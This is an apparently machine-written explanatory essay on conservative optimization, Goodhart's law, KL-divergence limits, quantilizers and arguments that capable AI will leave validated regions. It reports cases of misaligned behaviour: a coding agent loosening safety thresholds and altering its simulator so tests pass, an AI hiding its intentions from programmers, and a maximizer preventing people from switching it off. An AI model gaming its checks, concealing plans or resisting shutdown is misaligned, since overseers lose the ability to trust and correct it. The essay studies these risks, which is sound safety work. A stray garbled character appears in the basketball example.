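# Whether conservative optimization can keep pace with growing AI capability

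## Proxies, validated regions and limits on optimization

Conservative optimization is an approach to AI safety in which a system pursues a measurable goal, but its designers keep it in or near situations where they have checked that goal against what they want. The approach is a response to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Researchers disagree about whether this restraint can last as AI systems become more capable and the companies that build them compete to get more out of them.

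A基 basketball coach who recruits strangers by height wants players who win games. Winning is the true objective, meaning what the designer wants, which nobody ever fully writes down or measures. Height is the proxy, the measurable quantity that the coach optimizes instead. The base policy is how the coach recruited before adopting the height rule. The validated region is the set of situations and actions in which somebody has checked the proxy against the true objective. Here it covers people of roughly the same heights as ordinary recruits, because the coach has watched enough of them play to know that height and ability go together among them. The reachable set is everyone the coach could actually sign. For a village coach, it lies inside the validated region, and signing the tallest applicant is a decent rule. If the reachable set included everyone in history, the same rule would pick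 Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres), who owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

The AI version looks much the same. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an experiment in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger population of human drivers. The true objective was a low total commute time, the proxy was average speed, and the base policy was a common model of how people drive. Under the base policy, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so the proxy is a good one. When the researchers trained the autonomous cars to maximize average speed without keeping them close to the base policy, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true score (commute time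 with a minus sign) fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,000. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the data behind the correlation contained almost no cases like this.

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may disagree by any amount. Validation is therefore strong where the base policy often goes and weak where it seldom does. The definition also encourages people to treat "near the base policy" and "validated" as the same thing, but they aren't quite the same, because designers can check situations that the base policy never enters, and a base policy can do things that nobody has examined.

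An AI system's reachable set grows with its capability. In *Context disaster*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a system whose goal is to produce smiles. Early on, the best method it can find is to make people happy, and every test goes well. Later it develops molecular nanotechnology, and making tiny molecular smiley faces becomes more efficient. The system's goal and decision procedure stay the same throughout, but the wider set of options changes its best policy from one that humans would like to one that they would not.

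### Extremal Goodhart

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the ways a proxy can fail under optimization into four types. The most relevant here is extremal Goodhart. As *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains, people learn how the proxy relates to the goal by observing ordinary conditions, but the conditions that produce an extreme proxy score may be very different. Optimization pushes the system out of the region where the relationship held.

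They give two causes. The first is a model too simple for the new region. Suppose the true relationship between proxy and goal is a curve, but its higher-order terms are so small across the observed range that a straight line fits. Selecting for high scores moves the system to where those terms dominate, and the line is wrong there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example for language models. A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons to score outputs. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a system that optimizes its score will produce very long answers, past the point where extra length helps.

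The other cause is that the process changes in the new region. Wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a formula that is correct for the lower air fails higher up. Instruments can produce the same effect, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was built for. A better model can in principle fix the first cause, although a limited range of observations makes the right model hard to find. In the second case, the formula was already right for the region it came from, and more data from the lower air will not show what happens higher up.

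A sampling example from Garrabrant shows how the failure develops. The proxy U and the true value V follow a correlated two-dimensional normal distribution, which looks like a tilted oval cloud of points. We cut the cloud off at a large circle around the origin, so that no point outside the circle is possible. We then draw some number of points at random and keep the one with the largest U. With a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 5, the chosen point's averages are roughly as follows.

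| Points drawn | Proxy U of the chosen point | True value V of the chosen point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 5 | 0 |

For the first few thousand draws, more selection raises both U and V. The typical V for a given U is 0.8 times U, and that line meets the circle at a U of about 3.9. Beyond that, the correlation no longer matters, and the circle, which marks the boundary of what is possible, determines which point is selected. A point with a U of 4.6 cannot have a V above about 2.0, and a point with a U of 5 can only have a V of zero.

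Two features of the example carry over to real systems. First, the correlation of 0.8 holds for the whole cloud at every stage, because the points where it misleads are too rare to change it noticeably. A designer who keeps re-measuring it on ordinary samples will therefore see nothing wrong. Second, the decline is slow only because random sampling searches slowly. An optimizer that could solve directly for the largest U would reach the edge of the circle in one step.

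Of the remaining types, regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for lucky noise, so the true value still rises but by less than the score suggests. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy for its own aims, like a college player who lies about his height to impress scouts.

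*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that the four types tend to appear in order as optimization power increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. This is a rough rule, not based on measurements. Gao and colleagues' account is compatible with it. They attribute the falling true scores in their experiments mainly to the extremal type, and they expected no adversarial effects because their models (of the GPT-3 generation) were too weak to carry out such strategies. If the rule holds, a method's success against noise at low optimization power is weak evidence that it will handle the later types. Weak optimization may never reach the cases where the proxy fails, so extremal failures tend to arrive with little or no warning, which is why Demski and Garrabrant call this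 type "especially scary".

### Measuring optimization pressure

Limits on optimization are usually expressed in terms of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a base policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that π produces. It is zero when the policies are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

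The KL divergence from the base policy is easy to interpret in the simple case where outputs are drawn from the base policy until one falls in a chosen set, and that output is returned. OpenAI points out, in an explanation of how it measures Goodhart effects, that the divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the base policy. Accepting only the best 1 percent of outputs therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

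Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, exactly as in the table above. It resembles taking the top 1/N of the distribution, so one would guess a divergence of log N, and the guess is nearly right. Rank every possible output by proxy score and let u be its position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, that is, log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u. Under this density the average of log u is −1/N, which gives

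KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 10 this is about 1.4 nats, for 100 it is 3.6, for 1,000 it is 5.9 and for 10,000 it is 8.2. Ten times as many samples adds only a little over 2 nats, so best-of-N is almost guaranteed to optimize mildly. The billion draws that spoiled the sampling example come to 19.7 nats. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 samples. Its reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

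The formula behind these figures is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though much of the literature treats it as exact. In their counterexample, the base policy produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and the proxy prefers 1. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when the base policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the N samples, which is a reasonable assumption for long passages of text but not for yes-or-no answers.

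The other caution is more serious for this dispute. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can drift far in directions unrelated to the reward, or change its behaviour substantially through a tiny, well-aimed shift. So a figure of 10 nats has a definite meaning for one method on one task, but is much less informative as a general safety limit.

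### Where a limit can go

Conservatism here means any deliberate limit that keeps a system in or near the validated region. People who favour it differ on what to limit.

One proposal, mild optimization, is to limit how hard the system searches, so that it settles for a good result instead of looking for the best one. Yudkowsky's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer keeps going because it can always slightly raise the probability that at least one car is pink. Capping N in best-of-N sampling limits optimization in this way, as does using a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a base policy's actions.

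Current practice in training language models mostly limits how far the policy can move from the base policy. Designers choose a divergence budget K and look for the policy with the highest expected proxy reward among those whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most K. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, call this the "consensus recipe" against over-optimization, the regime in which the proxy score rises and the true score falls. The recipe doesn't limit how hard the system searches within the budget, so the search can include the tiny, well-aimed shifts just mentioned.

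The effect of a divergence budget also depends on how divergence is measured. Language-model training usually compares the probabilities of individual outputs, which can go wrong for a system that acts over time. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator where a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients. Because the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin, the optimized policy tends to give slightly less at each step. Its individual actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore measure divergence over the states a policy reaches as well as its actions, which comes closer to what "staying in the validated region" ought to mean.

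A designer can instead limit which outcomes the system may pursue, by forbidding some of them, penalizing side effects, or assigning a task so narrow that most of the world is irrelevant to it. *Mild optimization* rightly distinguishes this from limiting search, because a system told to paint the car with minimal side effects might still optimize as hard as possible to reduce those effects to zero. That would put the full optimization pressure on any subtle flaw in the measure of side effects. A list of forbidden outcomes is also a proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constraints in general move the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints.

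A single system can have all of these limits. For example, best-of-100 sampling with a content filter limits the search to 100 draws, which keeps the divergence before filtering to at most 3.6 nats, and the filter rules out certain outputs. But a system can also have one limit without the others, and evidence that one limit is safe or sacrifices little performance does not necessarily apply to another.

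### The three views

On the first view, a sufficiently capable system will leave any validated region, because it will find a higher proxy score somewhere outside the situations people have checked. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. It proves that, under certain conditions, a system pursuing a fixed objective defined over outcomes produces catastrophe once it is capable enough.

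The second view is that mild optimization is capable enough. A system that stops well short of the maximum can still do most of what people want from advanced AI, so it doesn't need to optimize into the region where the proxy fails. Marklund and colleagues support this view too, by proving that constraining capability by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes.

According to the third view, the validated region can widen as capability grows, because human overseers can keep checking new situations with help from AI systems they already trust. In iterated RLHF, an early form of this, developers collect new human comparisons on the latest version of a system each round and retrain the reward model on them.

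The views differ on four points. The first is how much useful performance a system gives up by staying near a trusted policy. The second is whether checking can grow as fast as the reachable set. The third is whether anyone can notice the edge of the validated region before a system crosses it. The fourth is whether developers will keep to a limit when a competitor gains by dropping it.

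## The view that greater capability must lead outside any validated region

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the strongest form of this view. They predict that a powerful AI will pursue its goal competently rather than malfunction, and that the best way for a strong system to achieve the goal will be very different from the best way for a weak one. Tests on the weak system can't reveal the difference because the harmful options don't exist yet.

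### A policy space that widens

In *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky argues that thorough testing before release does not by itself guarantee that an AI will behave well once it has new options. He is responding to a proposal from the philosopher John Danaher that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should ensure that an AI is safe. Yudkowsky compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different barrel, even if the two turn out to be alike. A system with new options is like a different barrel, so someone has to argue that its good behaviour will carry over, and Yudkowsky sees specific reasons to expect that it won't.

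He calls the main one "more options, more problems". Let U be the goal that the system pursues and V what humans truly value, on a scale where never running the system scores zero. Let Π₁ be the policies that the system can find and carry out early on, and Π₂ the wider set available to it later. The failure occurs when

E[V | the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U] > 0, but

E[V | the policy in Π₂ with the highest expected U] < 0.

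The two lines differ only in the set of policies. Greater capability widens that set because a more intelligent system can think of more policies and a system with more material power can carry out more of them.

A maximizer would leave the validated region because most of the policies it can find lie outside it. Suppose the designers have checked 1,000 policies, and each policy the system can find is equally likely to score highest on the proxy. If the system can find a million policies, the chance that the top scorer is one of the checked thousand is one in a thousand. If it can find a billion, the chance is one in a million. This holds whether or not any of the unchecked policies are bad.

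Yudkowsky has further reasons for thinking that options outside the validated region are bad. A goal learned from data may fit unfamiliar options poorly (extremal Goodhart), and choosing the option with the highest U favours overestimates, which get larger as the set of options grows (regressional Goodhart). He adds that the extreme values of a function often lie at the corners of its domain, which tend to be strange. For example, tiny molecular smiley faces are an extreme answer to the goal of producing smiles because they reduce a smile to the form that takes the fewest resources to make.

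In a fuller version of the smiles story, the system gains control of some simple robots and discovers that it can produce smiles by tickling people, and the programmers block this. The system then learns more about people and finds that heroin would score very well. By then it may also foresee that the programmers would object, and hide its intentions. Each patch blocks one way of producing smiles but leaves the incentive to produce them, so the system moves to the best method that the patches don't cover. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

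Marklund and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a utility company scores a coding agent on the number of power outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after identifying it, and they write that "no single bad outcome is inevitable". But they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

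Patching works well when failures are few and appear before they do much harm, as in much ordinary engineering. The argument needs the further claim that high-scoring loopholes are so numerous that a stronger system will always find another. *Context disaster* describes a strong expectation of failure but does not prove that failure must happen. It asks how surprised people should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if good behaviour in development fails to continue afterwards, and reports that those who expect alignment to be difficult would answer about 1.

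### The sharp left turn

In a 2022 essay, Soares described a sudden version of the problem, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI's abilities to generalize at some point far beyond its training, so that it quickly masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but he does not expect its good behaviour to generalize as far. A system with false beliefs about physics makes bad predictions and fails at its tasks, which pushes even very different systems toward accurate beliefs and effective reasoning. Nothing similar corrects a system whose goals differ from its designers', because it can pursue the wrong goals just as effectively.

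His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, and for most of history human desires served that end fairly well. Then general intelligence gave people far more options, including contraception. Human abilities still worked well beyond the environment that shaped them, but human desires no longer served genetic success as well.

The essay also claims that if abilities arrive in a jump, the reachable set may outgrow the validated region before anyone can check the new part. The analogy with human evolution is suggestive, but it is a single case, and natural selection could not inspect people or retrain them when their behaviour began to drift. Developers can do both with AI systems, at least while the systems are weak enough to correct. Much therefore depends on whether the jump is too fast for developers to inspect and retrain the systems in time.

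Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals by hand, so a system may end up pursuing goals only loosely related to what the training rewarded. The book compares this with the human taste for sweetness, which once led people to energy-rich food and now leads them to sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. It also stresses that engineers can learn from their mistakes only before an AI could overpower humanity, and that their methods must work on the first attempt after that point.

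This would all matter less if AI progress stopped near human ability. *The Problem*, an online document for governments and voters, rejects the idea of such a ceiling and concludes that building artificial superintelligence with the wrong goals would be "lethally dangerous". It also holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe, so the claimed inevitability depends on people building these systems.

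### A theorem about fixed objectives

Marklund and colleagues replace the stories with a mathematical model. A designer writes a proxy reward. An agent learns how its environment works, then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent produced it. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The model defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest expected true reward that any uninformed policy can achieve, and it roughly represents the world before the AI did anything.

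A superintelligent robot with a random reward function, which assigns arbitrary scores to the images from its camera, would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result would probably be terrible. The primordial value, V̄, is the highest expected true reward that an agent can achieve by fully optimizing a reward function that contains no information. The standard deviation of the true reward in this case is σ̄. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ and σ̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher. They place a safety threshold V† somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and call performance below it catastrophic.

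The last ingredient is attainability, the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments that might be the real one. A very specific outcome, such as an exact sequence of server logs over ten years, has a tiny attainability because it is probably impossible in the real environment.

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are unrelated to what the agent can attain. Under these conditions, if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

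information in the proxy ≥ (1/attainability) × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

Information here means the mutual information, in bits, between the proxy and the true reward. Attainability refers to that of the most attainable outcome, and Bern(p) is the distribution of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the proxy contains fewer bits about the true reward than this minimum, the agent's expected performance falls below the threshold.

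A toy case shows where the formula comes from. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and only a small fraction p are safe. Every outcome gets a random label from 1 to L. One label is then drawn, and the agent can attain only the outcomes that carry it, so each outcome has an attainability of 1/L. The designer has to write the proxy before the draw, and the agent then goes to the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score.

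The proxy is in effect a contingency plan with L entries, one for each label that might come up. If the designer provides no information, each entry is safe with probability p. Raising that probability to v takes at least KL(Bern(v) ‖ Bern(p)) bits. If one outcome in 100 is safe, making an entry certain to be safe takes about 6.6 bits, and making it safe half the time takes about 2.3 bits. The rewards under one label give no information about the rewards under another, so the designer has to provide these bits separately for each label.

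Concentrating on some of the labels doesn't reduce the number of bits needed. Making half the entries certainly safe and ignoring the rest takes an average of 3.3 bits per entry, which is more than it takes to make every entry safe half the time. The total number of bits is therefore at least L × KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄)), since V̄ equals p in this case. The general theorem has an extra margin of σ̄/2 because true rewards can also be negative.

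### How many bits?

Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a billion. The KL term is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits.

Dividing by the attainability gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not an impossible amount of information. It would fit on a memory stick, but collecting it would be harder. A person's choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need more than two billion such choices. Written descriptions of what people want could convey the information faster.

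Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures for a coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. The table shows what the theorem requires under different assumptions, with V† fixed at 0.5.

| V̄ + σ̄/2 | Attainability | Minimum information |
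| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits (290 bytes) |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits (290 megabytes) |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a billion | 9 billion bits (1.1 gigabytes) |
| 2 to the power of −8 trillion | 1 in a billion | 4 × 10²¹ bits (500 million terabytes) |

The bound grows in proportion to 1/attainability, but only with the logarithm of 1/(V̄ + σ̄/2). Making V̄ + σ̄/2 10,000 times smaller raises the bound by a factor of less than four. For the bound to reach hundreds of millions of terabytes at this attainability, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be around 2 to the power of −8 trillion, which means safe outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare.

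The coding example reaches such a figure by using the length of an outcome's full description. But the theorem depends on the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far smaller. If one outcome in 100 is safe, 6.6 bits are enough to pick one out, even if its full description takes up many terabytes. A defender could reply that almost every random terabyte of logs is gibberish, so logs of a working power grid are that rare. But that reply counts gibberish that no policy could produce along with failures that a policy could produce, because the theorem assumes that an outcome's reward is unrelated to whether the outcome is attainable.

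If an agent were powerful enough to bring about any outcome with certainty, every outcome would have an attainability of 1 and the bound would drop to 2.3 bits, because the designer would only have to name one safe outcome. The difficulty in Theorem 1 comes from not knowing in advance which outcomes will be possible. This difficulty overlaps with Yudkowsky's widening policy space, since new abilities make the future harder to predict, but it differs from simply having more options.

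### Where the theorem is weakest

In Theorem 1, learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other, which rules out generalization. But real preferences are related across similar outcomes. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike a similar one on Tuesday, and a reward model can learn that from examples.

Theorem 2 allows for some generalization by dividing the outcomes into known groups, called cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The formula stays the same, except that it uses the attainability of a whole cell, which is the agent's highest achievable probability of landing somewhere in it. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little for the coding agent. They consider an environment without randomness and assume that the outcomes within a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable.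 A cell is then no more attainable than any one of its members.

The result depends mostly on that assumption. If a cell instead contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the agent has about a 63 percent chance of being able to reach at least one, and the minimum falls from 2.3 billion bits to fewer than four. Some real categories are more like this. "The grid keeps running roughly as it does today" covers an enormous number of detailed futures, and a competent operator can nearly always reach one of them. When the minimum is this low, the theorem no longer shows that a short proxy would be unsafe, though it doesn't show that one would be safe either, because it gives only a lower bound.

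The designer also has to write the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. In the toy case, a designer who could wait until Nature had drawn the label would need one entry instead of a billion, or 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 billion. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limit and suggest updating the objective during use to reduce the burden. This would help only if somebody could judge the new situation correctly and the system still accepted the correction. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt both.

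The last assumption is that the agent knows its environment and chooses the exact maximum of the proxy. Marklund and colleagues drop this assumption in Goldilocks' Law, their result about constrained capability. They also say that their results apply to any objective from a modern industrial AI pipeline. But developers usually freeze a model after training, and a frozen model does not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective during use. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of whether it might behave as if it did to future work.

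Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give reasons to doubt that training ever produces an exact maximizer. A network can represent only some functions, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution. They don't find this reassuring, because a trained model that fails to satisfy its written objective adds a gap between the objective and what the model learned to the gap between the designer's intent and the objective. Their point makes the theorem's exact maximizer a less realistic model of a trained agent, but it doesn't make the agent's behaviour outside the validated region easier to predict.

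### Does the error have to win?

A separate objection is that even strong optimization need not go wrong. The proxy U equals the true value V plus an error X. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how often X takes extreme values. If X is independent of V and has sufficiently light tails, selecting for a higher U keeps raising the average V, without limit if V has no upper bound.

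Suppose, for example, that V and X are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 4, so that the proxy is mostly error. Among options with a given U, the average V is one-fifth of U. Options with a proxy score of 10 have an average true value of 2, and those with a score of 100 have an average of 20. The designer gets much less value than the proxy score indicates, but stronger selection always helps. If real proxies behaved like this, a system could leave the validated region without harm.

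The result is very different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Suppose V is still normal with a variance of 1, but the chance that X exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The chance of a V above 10 is about one in 10²³, while the chance of an X above 10 is one in 1,000. Nearly every option with a very high score therefore scores that high because of error. As selection becomes stronger, the average V of the selected options goes back to what it was with no selection.

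This can defeat a divergence budget too. If a base policy's proxy scores follow the same 1/x³ rule, with an average of 1.5, scores above a million occur with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy could produce such scores once in every 100,000 outputs and otherwise behave almost identically. Its average score would be about 15 higher, yet its KL divergence from the base policy would be only about 0.0003 nats, compared with 1.4 nats for best-of-10 sampling. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. A tight budget therefore doesn't guarantee that the true value will improve.

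"Catastrophic" here means only that the optimized policy ends up no better than the base policy. That is much less severe than the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and someone who trusts the base policy might even find it reassuring.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two models, and another 16,000 sequences written by a language model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normal in most of these tests, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best input they found 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in reward. So the trick described above didn't work on this model, at least with their search method. Both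 models were small by today's standards, and a reward based on profits or other real-world results could easily have heavier tails.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Light tails are not enough for the reassuring result, which also requires the error to be independent of the true value. The smiles example violates this requirement. In ordinary life, smiles are a decent sign of happiness, but in a world full of molecular smiley faces, the error is enormous because nobody is there to be happy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score fell as the proxy score rose, which also fits poorly with light-tailed, independent error. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the error was not independent of the true value, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

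They also give an example of how fragile the good result is. The true value V is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This proxy is better than one with the same error everywhere, since it is accurate for unusually good options. But excellent options are so rare that almost all the highest scores come from mediocre options with large errors. The average true value of the selected options never rises above 1, however strong the selection. It would have kept rising if the error had been just as large for excellent options.

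Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between the goal and the error more directly. When the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, optimizing the proxy still raises the goal without limit, even if the goal and the error are correlated, because the average goal is a fixed multiple of the proxy score at every level. Optimization can lower the goal only if the proxy is already negatively correlated with it in ordinary data, which a designer would notice. The normal case is benign because it assumes that the relationship inside the validated region continues forever outside it, which Yudkowsky denies.

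In the other example, the goal can't go below zero and has an average of 1, and the heavy-tailed error tends to be largest when the goal is small. Optimizing the proxy then drives the goal toward zero. In one version, the average goal among options with a proxy score above a large threshold m is roughly 1/m², so a threshold of 10 gives an average of about 0.01. A lighter tail makes the decline faster. If the tail is one power lighter, the same threshold gives about 0.001. Rules about tails that hold for independent errors can therefore be reversed when the errors depend on the goal.

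Selecting for a proxy can also do unlimited harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case in which the error's tail is thickest for the worst values of the goal. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so the proxy looks equally accurate everywhere by those two measures. Yet as selection for the proxy strengthens, the expected value of the goal falls toward minus infinity. Of these results, this one is closest to the disaster in the smiles story.

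They also offer a rough rule for independent errors with a power-law tail, one that falls like 1/x raised to some power. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting much more strictly than the top half can become counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is around the top 14 percent, and safely selecting the top 1 percent takes a correlation of about 0.99995. Best-of-100 sampling selects roughly the top 1 percent, so even modest optimization can be too much if the errors have this shape.

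Maier and colleagues use these results to argue that harmful over-optimization is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. Human preferences have many aspects that a proxy leaves out, and the error can grow along any of them, so they think the conditions for a good result are unlikely to hold. No one can calculate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal, which the designer lacks.

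The stronger half of this argument is that the breaking point is hard to locate. Not knowing the shape of an error is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the shape is bad. The supporting theorems cover particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues give no way to estimate which family describes a real system. A supporter of conservative optimization could also accept their conclusion, which is that developers should limit optimization and leave a safety margin, for example by stopping training early.

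### How much of "must" is proved

Adding options can never lower the highest available proxy score. A maximizer will therefore leave the validated region once it can reach an option outside it that scores higher than every option inside. This part of the argument is certain and requires no assumptions about human values.

Whether an option outside the region scores higher depends on the proxy. This is very likely for a goal like "produce as many smiles as possible", where more smiles always score higher. But a designer could write a proxy that scores every unchecked option below the worst checked one. A perfect maximizer of that proxy would stay inside the region at any level of capability, as long as the boundary had no loopholes. So greater capability does not logically have to lead outside every validated region. Defenders of the view have to argue that nobody can draw such a boundary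 well enough, or that a system confined by one would be too limited to be worth building.

The claim that leaving the validated region is disastrous depends on assumptions about what lies outside it. Marklund and colleagues prove the claim for a full maximizer with a fixed proxy that contains too little information. The amount of information required can be 2.3 billion bits or fewer than four, depending on how attainability is distributed within a category of similar outcomes. The results on error tails include cases where harder optimization keeps helping indefinitely, achieves nothing, or does unlimited harm. Nobody has shown which of these cases describes a highly capable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for the worst case is a judgement about how strange the best-scoring options will become, and checks on today's options can do little to confirm or refute it.

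## The view that mild optimization is capable enough

Supporters of mild optimization mostly accept the case against maximizers, but they deny that anyone needs to build one. Many valuable tasks, such as designing a bridge that can carry its load or finding a correct proof, have a point beyond which a better result hardly matters. Alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen envisions an assistant that runs experiments or solves mathematical problems for people who work on AI safety. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and admit that their method offers no way to reach the very best performance.

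MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. An owner who wanted a decent return doesn't need the extra profit that only a crash would bring. The argument is weaker when results matter only relative to a rival's, but plenty of useful work isn't like that. The remaining task is to build a system that reliably stops at a good result.

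### Why capping the goal does not produce mildness

A maximizing pink-car AI would keep going even if a second pink car added nothing to its utility. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting more cars would still make success slightly more certain. If each attempt to paint a car fails independently one time in 1,000, trying to paint one car gives an expected utility of 0.999, trying two gives 0.999999, and trying three gives 0.999999999. Stopping people from repainting the car or switching the AI off would also raise its expected utility.

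A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold, say 0.95. It may well paint one car pink and stop. But the rule doesn't favour that plan over one that reaches 0.99999999 by covering the planet in pink cars, since both pass. It also permits the satisficer to build an AI that maximizes, or to become one by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky therefore calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer would accept keeping its way of choosing but could also accept replacing it.

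A simple ban on building maximizers would be hard to write because ordinary tools already optimize a little. A thermostat brings a room to a chosen temperature, and a search routine can return the top result as easily as a random good one. A mild optimizer might build a stronger optimizer to do its work, just as a clever but lazy person might build a powerful AI. Yudkowsky regards this instability as the key subproblem of mild optimization.

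### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, such as the distribution of plans that skilled people would produce for a task. It ranks the plans by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q (measured by the base policy's probabilities), and picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A rough version with q = 0.01 would draw 1,000 plans from the base policy and pick at random among the best ten. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over everything the base policy might do.

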